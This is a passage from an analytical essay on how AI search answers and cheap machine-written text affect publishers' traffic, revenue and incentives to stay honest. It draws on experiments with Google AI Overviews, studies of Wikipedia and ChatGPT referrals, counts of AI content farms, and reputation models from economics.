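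Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how sensitive learning effort is to its reward, and that the answer probably differs between fields. Doctors, for example, have to train regardless of what AI can do. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some knowledge then survives even in a collapse, but how much depends on how well AI can replace human discovery. The same objection applies to Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, in which AI passes on information but never finds any.

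The evidence for the readers' version can also be interpreted in more than one way. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be solving fewer problems themselves, or they may be solving them in private chats where nobody else can read the answers.

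## How many visits AI answers take from their sources

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the damage AI does depends largely on how much of readers' time it diverts from producers. Nobody has measured that share directly, but economists now have good estimates of how often an AI answer replaces a visit to a website. A US court had little such evidence in September 2025, when it declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. Radsch (2026) recalls in *No Cure Without Evidence* that Judge Amit Mehta noted that no publisher had testified and wrote that there could be "no cure without evidence". Two economists began a randomised experiment four months after the ruling.

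### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second, of 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The third, of 295, had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for all their queries.

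Google showed an Overview, or would have shown one, on about 41% of searches in the first two groups. The trade news site PPC Land reports the results for those searches from the paper's June 2026 version.

| Searches that trigger an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without an organic click | 73% | 54% |

Agarwal and Sen's revised estimate is that an AI Overview reduced organic clicks by 39.8%. Organic clicks are clicks on links to outside sites that nobody paid Google to display. Clicks on ads did not change measurably, but people clicked on so few ads that a small change would have been hard to detect.

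On searches that triggered no Overview, the first two groups clicked about equally often, so the extension did not seem to change people's behaviour. These searches also help in judging earlier research. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, about half the rate of people who did not see one (Fortune, 2025). Google objected to Pew's choice of searches. If Overviews mostly appear on questions with short answers, people might click less on those searches anyway. In the experiment this bias was small. Among people who saw Google as usual, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an Overview than on those without, close to the true effect of 38% in the same draft.

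Nearly all of the lost clicks came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where Google puts it more than 87% of the time. An Overview further down had no measurable effect, but Google chooses the position, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways. Overviews took many clicks when people were looking for information, but had no detectable effect when they were trying to reach a particular site or buy something. The estimates for those last two groups are less precise because the groups were small.

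A second randomised experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, August 2026), also found that clicks fell by about 40% on searches with an Overview, according to Liu (2026) in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. The two results are so similar that the figure is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Agarwal and Sen's experiment covered only desktop computers, and the effect could differ on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen.

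At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked people how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easily they had found things. People who had seen Overviews gave about the same answers as people who had not, and in both groups more than 95% had noticed no change or were unsure. The claim in the headline of Radsch's article that Overviews "Give Users Nothing" goes too far. The survey measured people's impressions, not whether they had found the right answer or how long they had taken, and someone who reads a summary instead of opening two pages has probably saved a minute.

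People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 among people who saw Google as usual. They rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. Many participants dropped out of this group or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen do not treat the difference as a causal estimate.

### Wikipedia in three languages

Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but only began to do so in the European Union in early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to study search traffic to Wikipedia. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. They matched roughly 500,000 English articles with their German versions and 530,000 with their French ones, then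 compared monthly visits from search engines before and after the U.S. launch.

| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

German articles lost 10.8% of their search visits although few of their readers had Overviews. If English articles had lost the same share, they would have kept 89.2% of their visits. They kept 84.3%, which is 5.45% fewer visits than expected. The same calculation with the French edition gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million search visits a month.

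A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect of Overviews look almost three times as large. The decline that all three editions shared may be partly seasonal, since the second period includes the summer. ChatGPT and other chatbots, which Europeans could also use, may also have caused some of it. The 5% therefore estimates only the effect of Google's Overviews, and AI as a whole may have reduced visits to Wikipedia by more.

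The estimate assumes that, without Overviews, search visits to the three editions would have kept moving in parallel, as they roughly did before May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that the result would hold if the editions had drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, and 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a much larger fall of 16.5%, but it covers only three months after the launch and a less similar readership. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

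### From 40% of clicks to 5% of visits

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured how clicks change when an Overview appears, while the Wikipedia study averaged over all search visits to the English edition. Those included visits from countries without Overviews, from other search engines and from Google searches that showed no Overview.

To find out what a particular site loses, one can multiply three shares:

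share of visits that come from search × share of those searches with an Overview × share of clicks lost when an Overview appears

Suppose a site would get 100,000 visits a month without Overviews, half of them from search, and Google puts Overviews on 40% of the searches that lead to it. About 20,000 of those visits would come from the affected searches. If the site loses 40% of these, its total falls by 8,000 visits, or 8%. The result varies greatly between sites, as these invented examples show.

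| Site | Visits from search | Searches with an Overview | Loss of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper with regular readers | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| The site above | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Health advice site | 80% | 80% | 26% |

For Wikipedia's search visits, the first share is 100%, but the second must account for other search engines and countries. With 40% of traffic from the United States and about 90% of searches on Google, Overviews would have had to appear on about 35% of the relevant American searches to produce a 5% fall. That is high for 2024. According to Liu, Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found Overviews on only 15% of American searches in mid-2025, which would imply a fall of about 2%.

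Allowing for exposure, Wikipedia's loss therefore looks large compared with the losses in the experiments. One reason may be that Google shows Overviews more often on the factual questions that lead people to Wikipedia. Google also extended Overviews to other countries with English Wikipedia readers during those months. Or traffic to the language editions may have diverged for an unrelated reason, in which case the 5% estimate is too high.

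Similarweb found Overviews on 43% of American searches by July 2026. For a site that gets half of its visits from search, the increase from 15% to 43% would raise the loss from 3% of all visits to almost 9% in a year, even if people reacted to each Overview as before.

An 8% loss of visits is well short of what causes a collapse in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's example. If visits stand in for reading time, the loss would raise λ from 0.2 to about 0.26, and the stock of information collapses at about 0.5. If lies are cheaper to produce, the collapse begins at about 0.27. All of these numbers are only illustrative.

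### Fewer onward visits from ChatGPT

ChatGPT sends people to other sites much less often than Google does. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, when OpenAI introduced web search to ChatGPT. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never reached an outside site from it during those ten months. The gap between the two services was nearly as wide within households that used both.

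To estimate the share of visits that websites lose when people turn to ChatGPT, we also need to know how many searches ChatGPT replaces. The difference between 5.4% and 31.1% doesn't measure that loss, because a session can contain several questions, and many sessions, such as one spent drafting a cover letter, would never have been a Google search.

Shi and colleagues studied this in two ways. First, they followed about 1,000 households that became regular ChatGPT users. These households searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo for about a month, then less, and after 20 to 30 weeks their searching had fallen by about 39% from its earlier level. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who starts at the beginning of a job hunt will probably search more for a few weeks and less after finding a job, even if ChatGPT has no effect on their searching.

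The second test avoids part of this problem because OpenAI chose the date. On February 5, 2025, it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Gemini, Google's chatbot. Conventional searches did not change measurably overall. Among households that had searched least, they fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. Websites would lose roughly one search visit per household per week as a result, but the estimate is hard to accept because recorded ChatGPT use in those households rose by only about one session every nine weeks, far too little to replace so many searches. The records capture few conversations by people without accounts, which may explain the mismatch.

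The evidence that chatbots replace searches is therefore weaker than the evidence on Overviews. It is also dated. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, so its effect on websites may now be much larger than these records show. The share of ChatGPT sessions that included a visit to an outside site was also rising, from about 2.6% at the start of the records to a peak of nearly 7%.

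Sites that earn their money from advertising had a share of ChatGPT's referrals that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, academic sites and online tools received larger shares from ChatGPT than from Google. Free news sites are therefore among those with the least to gain if people move from Google to ChatGPT.

### Falling traffic with several possible causes

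Publishers have reported larger losses than these studies suggest, but most of their figures compare two dates and so include the effects of everything else that changed in between. A Similarweb chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows visits to top American news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, and many people lose interest in political news after an election.

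Similarweb also found that news was the only major category of website to shrink over the past year, by 5%, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If AI answers were the main cause, other categories that supply information would probably have shrunk too. Weaker demand for news would explain the drop better, and so would social networks sending news sites fewer readers, as Facebook had begun to do before Overviews existed.

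The timing of a decline can also rule out AI as its only cause. Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google had not made Overviews standard for the first 25 of those 36 months, and changes in how it ranked pages may have mattered more in that period. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website. Most would probably have ended that way without AI, since Overviews added only about 8 percentage points to the share of all searches without an outside click in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

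Referrals from Google are a more useful measure than total traffic because they exclude losses from social networks. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, found that its members' median referrals from Google search were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. For brands outside news, the decline was 14%. The 25% in the title of EMARKETER's *Google AI Overviews decrease referral traffic as much as 25%* is the upper end of the range in which most of the declines fell.

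Click rates, the share of people who click on a link after Google shows it to them, come even closer to isolating the effect of the results page. If fewer people look for news, Google shows the link less often, but the click rate need not change. If Google ranks the page lower, the click rate falls, but the publisher can see the change in ranking. Digiday reported that the Professional Publishers Association, which represents British magazines, told the UK's competition regulator that click rates for many of its members' brands had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year, even where rankings held steady. This suggests that something else on the page reduced clicks, and Overviews are the obvious candidate. But the association was campaigning against Google's AI features when it gathered the figures, and the members with the largest losses had the most reason to respond.

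Even a fall in click rates can overstate the effect of Overviews. According to PPC Land, the marketing firm Seer Interactive found that organic click rates on searches with Overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, but click rates on advertisements fell by 68%. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements when they hid the Overviews, so some of the decline Seer measured probably came from other changes, such as Google showing Overviews on different kinds of searches by the end of the period.

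Some publishers depend on search more than others. Liu reports that DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the UK regulator in 2025 that leaving Google Search to stay out of Overviews was "not commercially viable". The *New York Times* has many subscribers who open its app or type its name, and Overviews did not measurably reduce clicks from people looking for a particular site. The *Times* kept growing in 2026 while USA Today Co. shrank, but both companies' revenue includes print and much else, so the contrast is poor evidence about AI. It does show that a large publisher can grow while Overviews spread.

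### Google's claim about better clicks

Google says Overviews improve the quality of the visits websites receive. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has described clicks from pages with Overviews as "higher-quality clicks", from people who stay longer and are more ready to buy. Google has also argued that people search more when answers are easier to get, which could make up for fewer clicks per search.

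Agarwal and Sen tested both claims. People who saw Overviews stayed on the pages they opened about as long as people who saw none, and left within ten seconds or pressed the back button about as often, as Southern (2026) also reported in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. If Overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, these people should have been more engaged with the pages they opened. They also didn't search more often.

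Google's second claim could still be right over a longer period. Everyone in the experiment had already seen Overviews, and two weeks without them may be too short to change how often people use Google. The tests of quality also covered only what visitors did on the page. They did not count how many visitors subscribed, for example, which matters more to some publishers than time spent reading.

Links inside Overviews send few readers to publishers. They received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. In a separate panel, 900 American adults clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

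*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports a much higher figure, from a website that withdrew from those features for a few weeks. The site estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. This is compatible with the experiment's results, because Google still shows an Overview when one site withdraws, now with links to its competitors. The 21% estimates what a site loses when it alone withdraws, whereas the experiment measured what all sites would gain if the Overview disappeared. A site can be better off inside an Overview and still have fewer visitors than it would if Google had never introduced Overviews.

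### What a lost visit costs

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns between $9 and $31 from advertising per thousand page views. They assume that each page has about five advertising spaces, that the publisher fills 75% to 90% of them, and that it keeps 70% of what advertisers pay. At those rates, a site that loses 8% of its million monthly visits would lose between $700 and $2,500 a month, if each visitor reads one page. Over a year, that is less than a reporter costs, but a small newsroom may not be able to spare it.

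As a rough estimate, American newspapers would lose about $380 million a year if all of them lost the same 8% of their visits and digital advertising revenue fell in proportion from its 2022 level of $4.7 billion. That is around 1% of the annual advertising revenue they had already lost since 2005, mostly in print. Overviews cannot cause another loss as large as that earlier one, because newspapers now earn much less from advertising. The same 8% would matter more to a publisher that exists only online, because it has no print revenue.

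This calculation leaves out subscriptions. Many people first come across a newspaper through a search, and some of them later subscribe, so fewer visits now may mean fewer subscribers in a few years. None of the experiments followed readers long enough to measure this.

Some publishers have attributed much larger losses to Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed them for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90%. The average effect can't explain losses this large, because even a site that got every visit from search, with an Overview on every query, would lose only about 40% of its visits. Either Overviews replace an unusually large share of visits to sites like these, or the sites lost much of their traffic for another reason, such as a lower search ranking.

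### Why answers and aggregators have opposite effects

News sites lost visits when Google News closed in Spain, but websites gained visits when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews. Both services use other people's work to attract readers, so someone who knew only the research on aggregators might have predicted that Overviews would help publishers too.

An AI Overview can give readers more of the story than a headline does. Someone who reads the headline "Council votes on school closures" has to open the article to find out which schools will close, but an Overview can name them. Overviews take more visits from their sources than headlines do because they often give readers all they wanted, and they send few visits back because hardly anyone clicks on the sources.

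A source can lose visits even when AI answers cite it. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that it lost visits. Reddit seems to be an exception. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found more activity in Reddit communities after AI Overviews arrived. People often go to Reddit to take part in a discussion, which they can't do by reading an AI answer.

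How many visits a news site loses to AI answers depends on what its readers want. They still have to visit the site to follow a trial or read a favourite columnist, but they can get the verdict from an AI answer, even though the newspaper may have paid a reporter to sit in court for six weeks.

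## Cheap machine-written text and the value of a trusted name

The other half of the argument's fourth premise is that AI makes imitations cheap, and we can learn little about this from the history of newspapers. The web made it free to copy an article, but somebody still had to write the original. Before AI, content farms, which are sites that publish large volumes of cheap text to earn advertising money, had to pay their writers. AI makes new text nearly free, so a site's owner can fill it with articles that no search for copied passages will catch.

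### Writing a story and finding it out

Jamison (2024) wrote in *Journalism's Creative Destruction Opportunity* that the cost of written content had fallen by 99.96%. He took the figure from a chart by the investment firm ARK Invest, in which the cost of 1,000 words stayed at about $100 for over a century and then fell to $0.04 within two years. He concluded that acclaimed writers might survive on their reputations but that ordinary news journalists were "toast".

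Ten cents a word, Jamison's old price, is plausible for writing up what somebody already knows, but reporting costs far more. The *Washington Post*'s series on police shootings cost $400,000. If it ran to 20,000 words, the writing would have cost $2,000 at that price, or half of one percent of the total. The rest paid for finding out what the police had done, so cheaper writing would have saved almost nothing.

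Writing takes up a larger share of the work on short, routine stories than on investigations. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* in Ohio, wrote that relieving reporters of writing had freed up a day a week for each of them, according to SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*. That is a fifth of a working week, and writing probably accounts for a smaller share of an investigation.

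AI lowers the cost of imitating reporting much more than the cost of reporting itself. In a made-up example, a website earns $5 per 1,000 views, less than the $9 to $31 that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated for publishers. An investigation costs $2,000, a fifth of it for writing. A 1,000-word page that only looks like reporting costs $100 if a person writes it and $1 if AI does.

| | Cost without AI | Views to break even | Cost with AI | Views to break even |
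|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | $2,000 | 400,000 | $1,600 | 320,000 |
| Imitation | $100 | 20,000 | $1 | 200 |

With AI, the investigation needs 20% fewer views to break even, and the imitation needs 99% fewer. A publisher could once buy 20 imitations for the price of one investigation and can now buy 1,600. At Jamison's price of four cents, an imitation would break even after eight views, so pages can be profitable even on subjects too minor for anyone to have hired a writer.

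### What AI does in newsrooms

Jamison's figure also leaves out savings on the reporting itself, which are large for some kinds of work, most clearly searching records. The *New York Times* used AI to search about 3 million pages that the Justice Department had released about Jeffrey Epstein, along with 200,000 images and videos, according to its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. At a minute a page, one full-time reporter would need about 25 years to read the pages. The newspaper built a tool that answers reporters' questions about the files and cites the documents it used. Another of its tools scored more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for themes such as rambling. The newspaper wrote this account to win a prize, but few newsrooms could have paid people to do this work by hand.

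AI has also made it easier to follow local government. The *Plain Dealer* uses it to transcribe council meetings and search municipal websites for leads, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. A reporter can then search the transcript of a three-hour meeting for one vote. The evidence on translation comes mostly from OpenAI, which sells the models being used. Its *How news organizations are using AI* describes *Le Monde* and the Spanish group PRISA using them to translate articles, and says that *Le Monde*'s journalists gained time for reporting.

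The *Plain Dealer* has gone further than most papers in separating reporting from writing. In January 2026 it hired an editor for an AI "rewrite desk", according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Reporters hand in their notes, AI drafts the story, the editor checks it, and the reporter reviews it before publication. Business Report (2026) found that the paper was using the process mostly for brief, simple stories from the suburbs.

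These savings are small next to what the paper has lost. Its newsroom had about 400 employees in the late 1990s and now has 71. If all 71 were reporters who gained a day a week, the extra time would equal about 14 full-time jobs, compared with roughly 330 lost. Quinn is especially pleased with a tool that turns the paper's podcasts into articles, which drew more than 10 million page views last year. At $5 per thousand views, that is about $50,000, or perhaps one reporter's salary.

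The same tools also make it easier to reuse other people's reporting. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) draws on interviews with managers at four Norwegian news organisations in early 2025. The manager at NRK, the public broadcaster, was proud of investigations in which AI had uncovered important new information. The manager at the newspaper *Dagbladet* was enthusiastic about a tool that sped up "quotation stories", which rely mainly or entirely on other outlets' reporting. With AI, Hamilton's reporter, who spends six months inside a regulatory agency, may be able to finish in five, but rivals may also be able to rewrite the resulting story in seconds.

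Some costs of reporting have barely changed. AI could search the Epstein files because the government had released them, but it cannot persuade a frightened employee to hand over a document or notice that a nursing home smells of urine. The publisher also remains legally responsible for what it prints. Zornick, an editor, told the Reuters Institute that AI could misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, and wanted reporters to use it only as a starting point. If a tool finds 200 possible connections in a minute, someone still has to check each one before the newspaper names anyone.

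### Content farms and their advertisers

Content farms avoid these costs by leaving out the reporting. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, listed 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages as of March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). Its first count, in 2023, was 49, and rose to 125 within weeks, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. To be listed, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI text without significant human oversight, look like the work of journalists and not clearly disclose its use of AI.

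NewsGuard (2026) announced that its count of AI news sites had more than doubled in a year, to 3,006, and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling in a year works out to an average of about 125 new sites a month, so either growth had recently accelerated or NewsGuard had become better at finding sites. Better detection is probably part of the explanation, because NewsGuard had just introduced an automated detector built with Pangram Labs, which makes software for recognising AI text. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers and benefits from their alarm, but its count may well be too low. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone.

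Well-known companies fund many of these sites through automated advertising, usually without knowing it. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and several other brands beside the story. It had earlier found advertisements for 141 major brands on such sites within two months.

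Advertising money can support publishing on a large scale. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 18 sites that shared one account with AdSense, Google's service for selling advertising space on small websites. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they published more than 290,000 posts. At $1 each, 290,000 posts would have cost $290,000 and needed 58 million views to break even, while at four cents each they would have cost $11,600 and needed 2.3 million.

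Some imitations don't need advertising. NewsGuard links 358 of its 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the US House. *Explaining pink slime* (Rijo, 2026) notes that such sites have a place name, a masthead and a steady supply of stories about school boards and county budgets, but no newsroom. Better choices by advertisers would not stop people who publish to win votes. But search companies can limit the sites' audience. Huo found that ChatGPT used the fake sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

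### How much of the web and the news AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of online text range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran English-language pages through a detector called Open Pangram. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, but many were too old for AI to have written them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to Pew's methods note.

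Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) used the same detector but corrected for its errors, with help from a second detector on English pages. They estimated that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The correction does not explain why this is more than twice Pew's figure, because the estimates were higher without it. Language does not explain it either, because they found AI text on a larger share of English pages than of pages in other languages. Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI, which may have been a stricter test.

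He and Govindan counted whole sites, including only those made up mostly of machine text, and compared them with other sites in Bing's results for how-to questions. Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results, counts new articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The AI-written share in its count has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

| What researchers counted | Date | AI share |
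|---|---|---|
| English pages of any age (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages published since ChatGPT (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | 35% |
| Pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| Newest English sites, mostly machine text (He and Govindan) | Early 2026 | 21% |
| Sites in Bing's how-to results (He and Govindan) | 2025 | 14% |
| New English articles (Graphite) | Early 2026 | 50% |

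The figures from He and Govindan are minimums. In September 2026 the two researchers created 67 sites with the newest version of a commercial website builder, and their detector recognised none of them.

People see some of these pages more often than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages at the sites with the strongest links from the rest of the web, and on 27.5% of pages at the least connected sites. Graphite says that articles written mainly by AI rarely appear in Google or ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, *RAG Collapse* (2026) conflicts with this. It classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. The share was much lower for one of the two types of question the researchers asked. Still, if ChatGPT relies this heavily on machine text, it cannot be keeping most of it away from readers.

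Newspapers use AI too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) tested 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Their detector, made by Pangram Labs, where some of the researchers work, labelled 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. By topic, it was highest for weather, at 28%, and much lower for crime and war. Newspapers seem to use AI most on topics that need the least reporting, though the 12% share for health articles is less reassuring.

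The newspaper figure may have risen since. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version of the Pangram detector labelled 188 of 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026 as AI-written. However, the paper used the articles to test other detectors and did not estimate how common AI text is in newspapers generally. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram's label on about 98% of the articles, so readers can now ask a chatbot whether AI wrote something and get a good guess.

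They cannot learn from that guess whether anyone checked the facts. AI writes the *Plain Dealer*'s suburban stories from a reporter's facts, and people can invent stories without AI. AI use and accuracy are related in practice, though. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims, or details made up by AI, in 41% of articles that the detector labelled AI-generated. These articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain such claims, which implies a rate of about 5% for human-written articles. The studies of newspapers' lost revenue did not measure accuracy, so this is some of the most direct evidence that cheaper production can mean worse information.

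### When bad articles drive out good ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon" offers a price between what the two are worth. That is less than a sound car is worth, so owners of sound cars keep them. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more good cars disappear from the market.

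Suppose news readers value a checked story at 14 and an unchecked one at 2, but cannot tell them apart. If three-quarters of stories are checked, a story is worth 11 to readers on average, and it sells for that price. An honest publisher that spends 10 on each story makes a profit of 1. A publisher that skips checking and spends 4 makes 7, so more publishers skip it. Once fewer than two-thirds of stories are checked, the price falls below 10 and honest publishers lose money.

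If the honest publishers all leave, the price falls to 2, which is what readers think a dishonest publisher's story is worth. A dishonest publisher that spends 4 on each story then loses money too, and the market closes. With AI, its costs are close to zero, so it can stay in business at that price. Cheap writing therefore makes cheating more profitable at the start and lets a market survive with only dishonest publishers in it.

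Automated advertising fairly closely resembles Akerlof's market, because a buying tool may pay to reach a reader without checking whether the page is true. But it does not treat all sites alike. A study by He and Govindan looked for advertising services that accept only better sites or run auctions designed to raise publishers' income, and found them on 3.7% of sites made mostly of machine text and 6.3% of other sites.

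### What keeps a publisher honest

A newspaper hopes to sell to the same reader tomorrow, unlike Akerlof's car seller, who may never see the buyer again. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 that repeat business can keep a seller honest if the price is high enough, and Carl Shapiro developed the idea in 1983. A seller's reputation premium is the extra price or loyalty it earns for being known as reliable.

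Suppose checked stories cost *c_H* a year to produce and unchecked ones cost *c_L*. An honest publisher earns a premium *π* above its costs every year. If it secretly stops checking, it saves *c_H* − *c_L* for a year. Readers then find out, and it loses all its future premiums, which are worth *π*/*r* today at an interest rate of *r*. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

*π* ≥ *r*(*c_H* − *c_L*)

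With *c_H* at 10, *c_L* at 4 and an interest rate of 10%, the publisher needs a premium of 0.6. If AI cuts *c_L* to zero, the required premium rises by two-thirds, to 1.0, but the price readers have to pay rises by only about 4%, from 10.6 to 11.0. On these numbers, a trusted newspaper could stay honest if its readers accepted a small price increase.

The calculation assumes that only the dishonest publisher uses AI. But if an unchecked story costs 4 because somebody has to write it, an honest publisher also spends about 4 on writing, and the other 6 on finding things out. AI can remove the writing cost for both. The honest publisher then spends 6, the dishonest one spends nothing, and the premium needed is still 0.6. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's θ, a ratio of costs, falls to zero whether or not the honest publisher also uses AI. If AI also makes searching records cheaper, the temptation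 to cheat could even shrink.

In this example, the time readers take to notice a drop in quality matters more than the cost of writing. If they take *n* years, the publisher collects the savings *n* times before it loses anything, and the condition becomes *π* ≥ (*c_H* − *c_L*)[(1 + *r*)^*n* − 1]. With the original costs, a delay of five years raises the premium needed from 0.6 to about 3.7. Readers may learn the same day that a match result is wrong, but they may never discover an error in a story about a pension fund. AI could shorten the delay by making claims easier to check, or lengthen it by making fabrications more convincing.

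Reputation also protects readers only when the publisher expects them to return. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of sites made mostly of machine text and 8.6% of other sites. Tools for building a regular audience, such as newsletter software, appeared on 2.3% and 7.1%, respectively. The differences held within every category of site. A content farm that earns its money from one-time visitors has no future premium to lose, so Akerlof's account probably describes that part of the web better.

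Even an established name may be worth more to someone who plans to ruin it than to someone who would maintain it. A newspaper that earns a premium of 0.8 a year has a reputation worth 8 at an interest rate of 10%. The owner does better by keeping the paper's checks unless abandoning them saves more than 8. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on Brown Brothers Media, which bought failing news sites and filled them with AI text. The company stopped publishing after the investigation, at least for the time being.

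Old web addresses can serve the same purpose. He and Govindan identified sites in Bing's results that were mostly machine-written, and two-thirds of them had an archived page from before 2023. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had switched to AI under the same owner, so an old address doesn't prove that someone bought it for its name.

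### The experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung

Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, expected trustworthiness to gain value as it became scarce, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He tested this at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes the experiment, which reminded readers how hard it is to recognise AI images. Felix Hagemeister, one of the researchers, works for the newspaper.

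For two weeks in February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers, by email, and some visitors to its website to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which ones were AI-generated. The other half saw real pictures and were asked which countries they came from. People answered only 28% of the questions about AI correctly, compared with 88% of those about countries, so the first group had good reason to doubt that they could spot AI-generated pictures.

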